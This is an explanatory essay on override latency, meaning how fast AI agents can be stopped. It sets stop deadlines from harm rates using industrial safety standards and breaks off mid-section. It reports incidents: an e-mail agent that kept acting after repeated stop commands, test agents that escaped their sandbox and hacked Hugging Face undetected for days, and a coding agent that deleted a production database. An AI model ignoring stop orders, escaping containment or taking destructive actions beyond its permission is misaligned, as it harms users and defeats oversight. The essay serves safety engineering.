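# Override latency: setting, measuring and testing how fast an AI system can be stopped

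## What override latency is and when it counts as a safety property

Override latency is the time from when an order to stop an AI system is issued to when the system reaches a safe state. This order, called an override, may pause the system, end its run or hand control to a person. An operator, or a monitoring program acting for one, issues it. A safe state is a predefined condition in which the system causes no further harm.

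Override latency matters most for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks the next step of a task and software tools carry it out, often without a person approving each step. Khan (2026) writes in *Stop Means Stop* that such agents send e-mail, open tickets, modify databases, deploy code and authorize payments. Some of these actions cannot be undone. Stopping an agent that is doing damage helps only while there is still damage to prevent, so whether a stop works depends partly on how long it takes.

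Public discussion tends to treat a stop mechanism as something a system either has or lacks. The EU AI Act, as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a kill switch as "a mechanism that shuts an agent down before it can do more damage". The word "before" implies a time limit, but the description gives no number.

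In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, struggled to stop an agent that she had connected to her e-mail inbox using the agent software OpenClaw. She had told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of earlier exchanges to fit the model's limited working memory, and it carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, quotes Yue on having to run to the computer that hosted the agent. It stopped only when she had killed all the processes there, as she wrote in a screenshot that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The accounts rest on her own posts and differ on how much mail she lost, but the timing is clear in outline. Her override latency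 ran from her first stop command until she killed the processes on the host, including the time she took to reach it.

Yue's typed commands worked only if the agent complied, whereas killing the processes did not require its compliance. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that tests compliance by delivering a halt in the middle of a multi-step task and counting the commands the agent runs afterwards. From here on, override latency refers instead to how fast a stop takes effect when a component outside the agent enforces it.

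### One incident, several stop times

Suppose a company has a fleet of 200 agents that pay its suppliers. Each agent sends one $500 payment every 10 seconds, so the fleet sends 20 payments, or $10,000, every second. The company can tolerate a loss of at most $600,000, which the fleet sends in 60 seconds. A fault then makes every agent pay the wrong accounts, and the incident runs as follows.

| Seconds since the first wrong payment | Event | Interval that ends here |
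|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first wrong payment goes out | |
| 12 | A monitor raises an alarm | Detection, 12 s |
| 31 | The operator issues the stop order | Decision, 19 s |
| 34 | The last of the 200 agents has ceased to start new payments | Delivery, 3 s |
| 36 | The last payment under way has gone through or the bank has cancelled it: safe state | Settling, 2 s |

Delivery time lasts until every agent under the order has stopped starting new actions. Settling time is the remaining time until the actions already under way have finished or been cancelled or undone. Together they make up the override latency, which is 5 seconds in this case. The total response time, from the start of the harmful behaviour to the safe state, is 36 seconds. If a monitor issues the order itself, the 19 seconds of decision time can shrink to almost nothing, but more false alarms will stop a healthy fleet.

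Suppose that the control server acknowledged the order after one second and the operator's screen changed to "stopped". An operator who trusts the screen will report a one-second stop. An engineer who reads the agents' logs will report three seconds, or five after adding the payments still in progress. A manager who counts from the alarm will report 24 seconds, and accountants who count from the first wrong payment will report 36. All of these figures are correct, so a stop time is ambiguous unless the speaker names the events that started and ended the clock.

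People often get the end event wrong because the software that reports a stop is often separate from the tool that does the damage. Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and counted an action as done at its commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke it on its own. An e-mail reaches that point when it is handed over for delivery. In several frameworks, a tool running in its own worker thread still completed its action after the program that cancelled the run had received confirmation of the cancellation. Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported a timeout. Khan used small scripted probes with no language model, so these results establish that the gap exists but not how often an operator would meet it. That is reason enough to end the clock at the last effect on the outside world and ignore the confirmation message.

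A badly chosen start event can make a disaster look like a fast stop. Perez recounts a death on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom shortly before five in the morning and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. An escalator stops almost as soon as someone presses the button, so its override latency measured from the button press was very short, but the total response time was fatally long.

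Delivering a stop command quickly also does not help an operator that does not yet know its own system is causing the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

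### Averages, percentiles and the slow case

Even with the events fixed, a single number is a poor description of a stop, because the same order takes a different time on each occasion. Suppose that an operator stops one agent ten times for practice and times each stop from order to safe state. In seconds, and sorted from fastest to slowest, the results are:

2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 24

Suppose also that a stop must take effect within ten seconds of the order to prevent the harm. The ten timings average exactly 5 seconds, half of this deadline. Nine of the stops had at least 6 seconds to spare, but the other was 14 seconds too late.

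Each of these figures is a latency, a delay between two named events. Jitter is the variation in delay from one message to the next, and it would account for some of the scatter between 2 and 4 seconds. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest small share of cases, here the one stop that took 24 seconds. A percentile is the value that a given share of the cases does not exceed. The 50th percentile, or median, of this set is 3 seconds and the 90th is 4. Both are lower than the average, and neither reflects the late stop, which lies above the 90th percentile. A different control path, meaning the chain of components a stop order passes through, that took 8 seconds every time would never be late, even though its average, median and 90th percentile would all be worse.

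Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its guidance on running large web services, describes a service in which a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5 percent of requests take 20 times as long. Engineers who watch only the average would miss changes in the slow requests over the day. The chapter recommends using high percentiles, such as the 99th or 99.9th, to show a plausible worst case, and stating in every latency target how it is measured and under which conditions it holds.

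The tail of the latency distribution matters more when one order has to reach many recipients. *The Tail at Scale* describes a hypothetical server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes one second in one case out of a hundred. A request that must wait for answers from 100 such servers is that slow 63 percent of the time. A stop order to the payment fleet works the same way, since the fleet has not stopped until its slowest agent has. If each of 200 agents independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a slow delivery, about 87 percent of fleet-wide stops would include at least one slow agent.

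### When a late stop is a failed stop

A real-time system is one in which lateness is an error. Whether a computation in such a system is correct depends on both its logical result and when that result arrives (Shin and Ramanathan, *Real-Time Computing*, 1994, a survey of the field). For example, a car's computer fails if it correctly detects that a wheel has locked but releases the brake only after the car has begun to spin. The same principle applies directly to stopping an AI system.

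A real-time system guarantees a result by a deadline, which is different from being fast. *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* points out that e-mail is orders of magnitude faster than a letter, yet neither is a real-time service for a message that must arrive within three minutes, because neither guarantees it. The deadline comes from the job, not from how quickly the available computers run. Shin and Ramanathan give the example of an air-defence system that must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. That limit determines shorter deadlines for the steps along the way, such as 0.2 seconds to identify the missile.

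Real-time systems researchers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if a miss can have catastrophic consequences, firm if a late result is worthless but does no great damage, and soft if a late result loses value as time passes. Pinho (2023), in *Real-Time Parallel Programming*, finds that hard and soft are enough for most purposes. An agent drafting a report that nobody wants any more has a soft stop deadline, because each extra minute wastes some computing time. An agent about to send one mistaken meeting invitation has a firm deadline, because stopping it after the message has gone is useless, but the mistake requires only an apology.

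The payment fleet's losses grow evenly, by $10,000 a second, so whether its 60-second deadline is soft or hard depends on what the $600,000 limit represents. If it is only a planning figure, the deadline is soft, and a stop at 65 seconds is worse than one at 55 only by the extra $100,000 lost. If the company could not pay wages after losing more than $600,000, the deadline is hard, because a stop at 65 seconds allows the harm it was meant to prevent. Override latency is a safety property only when the deadline is hard in this sense, and is otherwise a matter of cost and convenience.

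The distinction changes what an operator has to promise. Google, writing about services such as search, considers it unrealistic to demand that a service meet its latency target every time and recommends an error budget, an agreed rate of misses. That is sensible when a miss means a slow page load. With a hard stop deadline, a miss during a real incident is itself the accident. Designers of hard real-time systems therefore look for what Pinho describes as a worst-case value, a safe upper bound on the response time in every execution, so that they can show at design time that the system will meet its deadlines. Shin and Ramanathan caution that designers often take these worst cases from simulation and testing, and that reality may exceed them on rare occasions. A guaranteed stop time therefore depends on the assumptions about load, faults and network used to calculate it.

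### Emergency stops and temporary interventions

An emergency stop ends the process, and the operator has to restart it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, contrasts this with an intervention, a temporary change after which the automation resumes. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself can pause the manoeuvre while a group of small children passes, then let it continue. Herrmann's other example is the automatic brake assistant in trucks. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close ahead and trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant would switch itself back on and signal that it had done so.

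Both kinds of override have a latency, and a deadline applies to both in the same way. They differ in their consequences for the person who presses the button. Herrmann argues that people would rather let a doubtful process run than use an emergency stop, because the interruption is expensive and the restart slow. He supports this with examples rather than experiments. If he is right, a reversible pause that causes little disruption could shorten the 19 seconds that the payment fleet's operator spent deciding, even if the order travelled no faster.

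A full stop can also do harm. An escalator that halts without warning may injure the people on it, as Perez notes, which is one reason a safe state need not mean switched off. For the payment fleet, the safe state might be a hold, in which the agents keep running but their payments collect in a queue, and no money leaves the company while someone checks the account numbers. A timer that lifts the hold automatically, as in Herrmann's truck, would be a mistake here. The truck's brake assistant was working properly when the driver suspended it, but the fleet would go back to losing $10,000 a second.

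## Setting the deadline from how fast harm builds up

The payment fleet's 60-second deadline is its tolerable loss of $600,000 divided by a loss rate of $10,000 a second. Designers of machine tools, cars and chemical plants derive their stopping deadlines in a similar way, and they have learned from long practice where the simple division goes wrong. They have had to decide when the clock starts, how fast to assume harm builds up and how much margin to keep. Anyone who sets a deadline for AI agents faces the same choices.

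### Machinery: how far away the safeguard must stand

A light curtain is a set of light beams in front of a dangerous machine. A hand that breaks a beam triggers a stop, but the machine takes a moment to come to rest, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that the hand cannot arrive first. The international standard for that distance is ISO 13855, whose third edition appeared in November 2024 and which goes back to a European standard of 1998, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the sensor maker's standards expert. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by another manufacturer, gives the current formula:

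S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres, the least distance between the point where the safeguard triggers and the hazard.
- K is the speed at which a body approaches: 2,000 millimetres a second for a hand or arm, 1,600 for a person walking.
- T is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the sensor triggers until the machine no longer poses the risk.
- DDS is the reaching distance, which is how far a hand can get past the safeguard before it triggers, for instance between two beams.
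- Z is a supplement for matters such as measurement error or brakes that weaken.

The 2010 edition of the standard used a shorter formula, S = K × T + C, where C was the intrusion distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) uses the term "reaching distance" instead.

In an invented example, a press's control system needs 0.03 seconds to react and its ram needs 0.15 seconds to stop. The designer adds 0.02 seconds for tolerance, so T is 0.20 seconds. The hand covers 2,000 × 0.20 = 400 millimetres in that time. If DDS is 130 millimetres and Z is 20 millimetres, S is 400 + 130 + 20 = 550 millimetres. Because this exceeds 500 millimetres, the standard allows the designer to recalculate with the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, provided S is at least 500 millimetres. The new result is 320 + 150 = 470 millimetres, so the designer uses the minimum and places the curtain 500 millimetres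 from the ram.

The same formula gives a deadline if the distance is fixed. If a pillar leaves room for only 350 millimetres, T can be at most (350 − 150) ÷ 2,000 = 0.10 seconds. The factory must then either halve the press's current stopping time or use a different safeguard.

Two features of this method carry over to software. First, a designer who measures T uses the highest of ten measurements rather than their average, as Pilz explains. Second, the calculation depends on a limit to K. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling and covers only people aged 14 and older. Within those limits, human anatomy keeps the hand's speed close to the assumed speed. An AI agent's speed has no comparable limit unless somebody builds one.

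### Road vehicles: from the fault to the hazard

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, uses a quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports the definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The interval assumes that no safety mechanism acts. *FTTI* (2024), from the teaching blog FuSa Bitesize, gives the example of a car that must not accelerate on its own, with an interval of 500 milliseconds.

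Engineers can calculate this interval with simple mechanics. Suppose a car stands one metre behind a pedestrian and a fault makes it accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The distance it covers is half the acceleration times the square of the time, so it travels 25 centimetres in half a second and reaches the pedestrian after one second. The interval in this situation is one second. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) applies kinematics and risk tolerances to commercial trucks. Because the interval is defined as a minimum, the engineer has to consider every situation in which the fault could occur and use the shortest result.

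The time to detect the fault plus the time to react and reach a safe state must then fit within the interval. ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault began, but judge subjectively when the situation became hazardous, which marks the end of the interval. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, which a computer calculates from distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and similar factors. Engineers inject a fault, time how long the score takes to pass a threshold, and adopt the shortest time as the interval. People still use judgement to choose the threshold, but it is a single number that others can inspect and dispute, like the $600,000 for the payment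 fleet.

### Chemical plants: the part of the time nobody can use

In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented function is a sensor, a logic controller and a valve or switch that together bring the process to a safe state. IEC 61511, the standard for these functions, sets them a time limit called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, an entry by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The entry adds that the function should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

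Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the committee that maintains the standard, considers the term "process safety time" misleading. He gives the example of a reactor whose cooling pump fails. Process safety time starts when the pump fails, but the temperature sensor may take minutes to reach its trip point. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor then warms up through its normal range, and the heat takes more time to pass through the metal sleeve around the sensor. The safety function cannot use any of those minutes. The committee therefore plans to replace the term in this requirement with "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the sensor reaches its trip point. The change had not been published by February 2026, when IEC (2026) put on sale a package that still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

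Marszal also objects to specifying only a total time for the whole function, because the valve supplier needs to know how long the valve may take. His firm's usual specification allows 10 seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic controller and eight for the valve, since a valve closes at roughly an inch a second. A 30-inch valve needs about 30 seconds, and the engineer may accept it only after confirming that the process leaves that much time.

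Sources disagree on how much of the available time to leave as margin. A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should respond within half the process safety time, but Marszal says it need only respond faster than the full process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, says the margin covers slowing with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. The half-time rule would then allow the response time to double. Over ten years, that is linear growth of 10 percent a year or compound growth of 7 percent, which Dearden finds disconcertingly high for a sound design. He prefers to estimate the growth for each part and set the margin from that, and suggests 0.5 percent a year for logic and electrical parts.

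### From the hazard to a deadline for AI agents

The method for an AI system has the same steps. Someone estimates how fast harm accumulates, fixes the largest total that the organisation can tolerate, and divides:

deadline = H ÷ r, where r = N × f × p × h

H is the total harm that can be tolerated, and r is the harm rate. N is the number of agents, f is the number of actions each takes per second, p is the share of those actions that are harmful in the fault under study, and h is the harm each harmful action does. For the payment fleet, r is 200 agents × 0.1 payments a second per agent × 1 × $500 = $10,000 a second, and the deadline is 60 seconds.

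tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a post on an engineering blog, runs the calculation the other way. An agent that makes 50 calls a second to a paid service at five cents each costs $2.50 a second, and multiplying this by the time a stop takes gives the least that any incident will cost. The multiplication starts at the decision to stop, so the result is a floor. Everything the agent spends before anyone notices comes on top.

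Choosing r needs the most care, because the deadline has to hold for a faulty fleet. The value of r should be the highest rate that the surrounding system permits, which may be higher than the rate in normal logs. The payment fleet normally sends one payment per agent every 10 seconds. If the fault also made each agent send a payment every second, the rate would be $100,000 a second and the deadline would be 6 seconds. The 60-second deadline is sound only if a component outside the agents enforces the normal pace.

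An agent may also do several kinds of harm at once. ISO 13855 requires a separate distance for each hazard zone, and the largest one governs. Similarly, each kind of harm an agent does needs its own deadline, and the shortest one governs. If every wrong payment also sent a supplier's invoice to a stranger, and the company could tolerate 600 such disclosures, then at 20 disclosures a second the deadline could be no longer than 30 seconds, even if the financial loss alone would allow longer. A legal limit, where one applies, can be shorter still.

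### Dividing up the 60 seconds

The response-time budget divides the time before the deadline among the steps of a stop. The company might divide its 60 seconds as follows.

| Step | Seconds | Time since the first wrong payment | Loss so far, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 20 s | $200,000 |
| Decision | 15 | 35 s | $350,000 |
| Delivery | 10 | 45 s | $450,000 |
| Settling | 5 | 50 s | $500,000 |
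| Margin | 10 | 60 s | $600,000 |

The last column assumes that money is lost at the full rate until each step ends. The true loss would be somewhat lower, because the agents stop one after another as the stop order spreads. Override latency may take 15 seconds, a quarter of the total time. The operator also has 15 seconds to decide, and whether people can decide that fast is a separate question.

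Each number is a target for one team, as Marszal recommends for valves and sensors. The incident in the previous section ended after 36 seconds, well within the deadline, but the decision step took 19 seconds, 4 more than its share. With the same decision time, the stop would have taken 54 seconds if detection, delivery and settling had all used their full allowances, which is inside the margin.

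The detection step has a dead time, as Marszal's reactor does. Suppose the monitor raises its alarm only after $300,000 has gone to unknown accounts. Thirty seconds have then passed before anyone can act, and the remaining steps need all of the other thirty, which leaves no margin. A lower alarm threshold would restore the margin but cause more false alarms.

The 10-second margin allows the stop to become 20 percent slower, from 50 seconds to 60. Dearden's reasoning about wear applies here, except that a company can change its agents in an afternoon, while the reactor around an ageing valve stays much the same. If the company adds 40 agents, the harm rate rises to $12,000 a second and the deadline falls to 50 seconds, which leaves no margin even though the stop is as fast as before. The company therefore has to recalculate the deadline whenever it changes the number of agents, their pace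 or the size of a payment.

### Gaining time without a faster stop

Under the formula, engineers can make a stop succeed by shortening the response time or by slowing the harm, which lengthens the deadline.

A rate limit caps how many actions pass in a given time. If the server that forwards payments to the bank let through at most 10 a second, half the normal flow, the harm rate would fall to $5,000 a second and the deadline would double to 120 seconds. But every day, the company's payments to suppliers would take twice as long to go out. A cap just above normal traffic would cause almost no delay. It would not extend the 60-second deadline, but it would keep the deadline from falling to 6 seconds when faulty agents speed up. The cap has to apply to the whole fleet, because with a limit on each agent, the total could still grow as agents are added.

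Delayed execution holds each action for a while before it takes effect. Suppose the company holds payments for two minutes in a queue from which it can still withdraw them. No money leaves until 120 seconds after the first wrong order, so the deadline moves to 180 seconds, and a stop within the first two minutes prevents the loss. This works only if the monitor examines orders as they enter the queue and the stop freezes the queue. A monitor that watches the bank account will detect nothing for two minutes. If the stop halts only the agents, the queue keeps sending the payments already in it, and a stop at 50 seconds still costs $500,000, as it would have without the delay.

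Approval requires a person to agree before an action takes place. Nobody can review 20 payments a second, so the company would have to restrict approval to rare and dangerous cases, such as the first payment to a new account number. This might produce a few requests an hour in normal operation. During the fault, every payment would trigger a request, and no money would leave as long as unanswered requests are refused. The flood of requests would also serve as an alarm. The weakness is that reviewers may become careless during the quiet months before a fault. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes Brandwine, an Amazon security engineer, who expects people asked for repeated approvals to do a good job at first, then an "okay" one, and quite soon a poor one.

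A faster stop gains less time than these measures, at least for this fleet. Cutting delivery from 10 seconds to 1 would add 9 seconds to the margin, and an instantaneous override would add only 15, the time that delivery and settling now take. Halving the harm rate would add 60 seconds. However, a faster stop does not disrupt ordinary business, whereas caps, queues and approvals slow every payment, including the correct ones. A two-minute hold would be barely workable for agents that answer customers in a live conversation.

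The tianpan.co post recommends the cheapest switch that works faster than the harm builds up, so slower harm also allows a cheaper switch. In the post's comparison, a signal pushed straight to the running program takes from milliseconds to a few seconds, a setting that programs look up at intervals takes up to about a minute, and releasing a new version of the software takes minutes to tens of minutes. Only the pushed signal fits reliably into the fleet's 10 seconds for delivery. If the fleet sent one payment a second, the deadline would be 20 minutes and the setting would be fast enough.

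### When harm does not grow evenly

Dividing by a rate works only when harm builds up through many small acts. If a single agent could send $600,000 in one payment, the deadline would be just before that payment left, however slowly the rest of the fleet worked.

PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, lost its production database in this way in April 2026, according to accounts that go back to a social media post by its founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it deleted the database with a single command, using an access token with broad permissions, as Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports. The cloud provider, Railway, ran the command, and its interface wiped the backups too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire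 company database in 9 seconds*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* writes that the sequence "reportedly" took nine seconds. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, a figure that also appears in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary.

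No manual stop could have met a nine-second deadline. The payment fleet's budget allows 20 seconds for detection alone, even with a purpose-built monitor. Stopping the agent after it sent the command would not have stopped the deletion, because Railway's servers were carrying it out. Even an automatic stop with no delay would have had to act before the agent sent the command, or on Railway's side.

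Measures that gain time would have helped here. If the provider had kept deleted databases for 24 hours before erasing them, the deadline would have moved from nine seconds to a day. A required approval, or a token without the right to delete, would have blocked the command, and backups that the token could not reach would have limited the damage to an interruption. An irreversible act can be stopped only before the commit point that Khan describes, and an operator can extend the time before that point only in advance.

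Harm can also accelerate. ISO 13855 now includes a calculation for machines that move by themselves, and it adds distance for the hazard's own movement during the response time, including any further acceleration before the control system has reacted. Agents that start copies of themselves need a similar correction. Suppose one faulty payment agent, which sends $50 a second, starts a copy, each copy does the same, and their number doubles every minute. The simple division gives 600,000 ÷ 50 = 12,000 seconds, more than three hours. With steady doubling the loss reaches H after

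d × log₂(1 + H × ln 2 ÷ (r₀ × d))

seconds, where r₀ is the starting rate, d the doubling time, log₂ the base-2 logarithm and ln the natural logarithm. For the example this is 427 seconds, or about seven minutes. At that point some 140 agents are at work.

When the number of agents grows exponentially, capping it can extend the deadline more than raising the tolerable loss or slowing each agent. Raising the tolerable loss to $1.2 million would postpone the deadline by only one minute, and halving each agent's pace would postpone it by about the same. With a cap of 20 agents, growth ends after a little over four minutes, the loss continues at $1,000 a second, and the deadline becomes about 13 minutes. Without a cap, a stop that comes a minute late doubles the loss. The stop order also has to cover copies created while it is spreading. If new copies appear faster than the order reaches agents,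 it will never reach them all.

### Whether emergency stops come too late

Cases like PocketOS have strengthened the argument against relying on emergency stops. Michael Vallas of Goldilock Secure, a security vendor, writes that by the time staff have reviewed, confirmed and passed on an alert, an agent may already have reached critical systems or backups. TechRadar's *Every organization has to invest in getting this right* (2026) quotes Sumit Dhawan, head of the security company Proofpoint, on a recent cyber heist that took 27 seconds. Neither man concludes that companies should give up on stopping. Vallas wants software alerts to trigger an immediate physical disconnection. That would remove the slow human steps, but it would not have recalled a deletion command that Railway had already received.

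Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, made a related argument, more about priority than speed, in a blog post in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports his comparison with a car, in which the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension keep people safe and the emergency brake is "a last resort". He wants engineers to control outcomes regardless of which model is running, and to give an agent at most the permissions of the person operating it, often far fewer. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) adds that he distrusts good behaviour because models push towards their objective and will go through any gap in the boundaries. AWS sells the infrastructure on which companies would build such boundaries, so Garman has a commercial interest in the conclusion, though the PocketOS token supports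 his point about permissions.

By contrast, *Netskope CEO Sanjay Beri* (Alspach, 2026) reports Beri's view that companies now need their own AI kill switch because no regulator or platform provider will rescue them. Beri heads the security company Netskope and has a commercial interest of his own.

The harm from a fault is a rate multiplied by a duration, so it helps to reduce both. Permissions, checks and caps reduce the rate, while a stop reduces the duration. Suppose the company adds a check of account numbers that catches 99 percent of the fleet's wrong payments. The remaining 1 percent still costs $100 a second, which reaches $600,000 in 100 minutes and $8.64 million in a day. A stop after 50 seconds would limit the loss to $5,000. Detection would probably take longer, since only one wrong payment would get through every five seconds, but the company would have 100 minutes to notice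 before the loss reached $600,000.

Garman's ranking is right for acts that a single command completes, because no stop can be quick enough and the boundary has to hold. It is weaker for harm that accumulates. In machine safety, a sensor that stops the press is often the main protection for the operator's hands. Designers accept this because they have calculated how fast a hand approaches, measured how long the press takes to stop, and placed the sensor accordingly. A stop can also be the main protection against harm from AI agents where a cap limits the harm rate and the total response time fits within the deadline.

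## The time people need to notice a problem and decide

The payment fleet's budget allows its operator 15 seconds to decide, and in the incident the decision took 19. In that time the operator has to notice the alarm, understand what is wrong, confirm the authority to stop the fleet, and press the stop button. Suppose the operator spent 3 seconds noticing, 9 understanding, 6 asking the supervisor at the next desk and 1 pressing the button. A better button would save at most 1 second. If the supervisor had been at lunch, getting an answer could have taken half an hour, and the fleet would have paid out another $18 million.

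### Eight days before an alarm

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long people can take to notice a problem and decide what to do. The OpenAI agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, on machines without direct internet access. They got out through Artifactory, a store that supplied those machines with software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these times.

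| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI staff find unusual activity in Artifactory and open a security incident |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
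| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to Hugging Face |

More than eight days after the first disclosure, the monitoring tool raised an alert about odd calls by accounts connected with Artifactory, where agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face had already ended on 13 July. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cite people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that their report had "several inaccuracies" but did not name any. OpenAI's timeline, published later, supports that order of events. Even an instantaneous override after the alert would therefore have prevented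 nothing at Hugging Face.

People at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem much earlier. Artifactory went down late on 4 July after sustained activity by the agents. The staff who restored it closed the weakness through which agents had gained administrator rights, but within twelve hours agents were trying the rebuilt store again. OpenAI did not begin to stop the test runs until two weeks after opening that first incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI took three more days to connect the attack to its own agents.

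The alert did not lead to a quick stop either. Between 12:03 and 17:37, the agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI also had to trace the alert to ExploitGym in that time, so it probably spent much of the five and a half hours working out what was happening and little of it acting.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people on call may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

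This rule addresses both understanding and authority, because people who are still unsure after half an hour have to pause and need nobody's permission. Whether half an hour is short enough depends on the deadline. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command to control over several clusters of servers, so a pause after an hour would have prevented much of the damage. The payment fleet would lose thirty times the tolerable amount in 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, about behaviour it now knows to look for.

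### When a nuclear plant may count on a person

In nuclear engineering, a safety analysis "credits" an operator action if it relies on somebody performing that action in time. The American standard for such credit is ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, it provides a basis for deciding whether an operator may carry out a safety action or the plant must do it automatically, and its time intervals should fall within the range of empirically valid response times and include a safety margin.

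The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* makes a similar comparison for fires, when operators may have to leave the control room and work valves by hand. It compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the cue for the action, such as an alarm, until harm would occur if nobody acted. The time required is the diagnosis time, in which the crew finds out what is wrong and decides what to do, plus the implementation time, which includes fetching tools, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that it worked.

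The plant estimates the time available from how the fire and the reactor behave. It measures the time required by having an established crew perform the action, as realistically as possible. If the crew finishes within the time available, the action is feasible. NRC gives the example of a crew that succeeds once in three attempts, which shows that the action is possible without showing that anyone should rely on it. To be reliable, the action has to work repeatedly, with different crews and under varying conditions. The full condition is therefore:

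time available > diagnosis time + implementation time + extra time

The extra time covers whatever the demonstration leaves out. A door may be locked, a handwheel stiff or a radio erratic. Smoke and noise slow people down, and crews differ in strength, memory and how they cope with pressure. In 2004, a panel of experts estimated how much extra time was enough, as part of an attempt to write a binding rule that NRC later abandoned. In that exercise, the panel suggested a factor of two, meaning that the time available would be twice the time the demonstration took. NRC includes the exercise as an illustration and says that analysts need not always use that factor.

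Suppose a plant has 30 minutes from the cue until the harm. A crew takes 6 minutes to diagnose the fault and 8 to open the valve. Doubling that 14-minute total gives 28 minutes, so the action passes. If the crew had taken 16 minutes in all, the action would still be feasible, but the plant would have to justify a smaller margin, speed up the work or find another form of protection. NRC's suggestions include more staff, equipment stored where the crew will need it, and fire barriers or automatic sprinklers that need no operator.

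The definition of the time available determines when the clock starts. A reviewer of an NRC draft about crediting operators asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?", wanting to know whether the draft meant from the start of the event or from its detection (NRC, 2008). The time between the two is the same dead time that Marszal objects to in chemical plants.

NRC also separates actions that need a diagnosis from those that do not. In a preventive action, the crew learns where the fire is and immediately carries out the steps the procedure lists for that area, whatever the other instruments show. In a reactive action, the crew first has to notice an unwanted change in the plant and work out the remedy. Preventive action spares the crew this diagnosis, the slowest and least predictable part of the response, because the procedure's writers chose the steps in advance. However, crews will sometimes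 take steps that the fire did not require.

### The reaction that nobody tested

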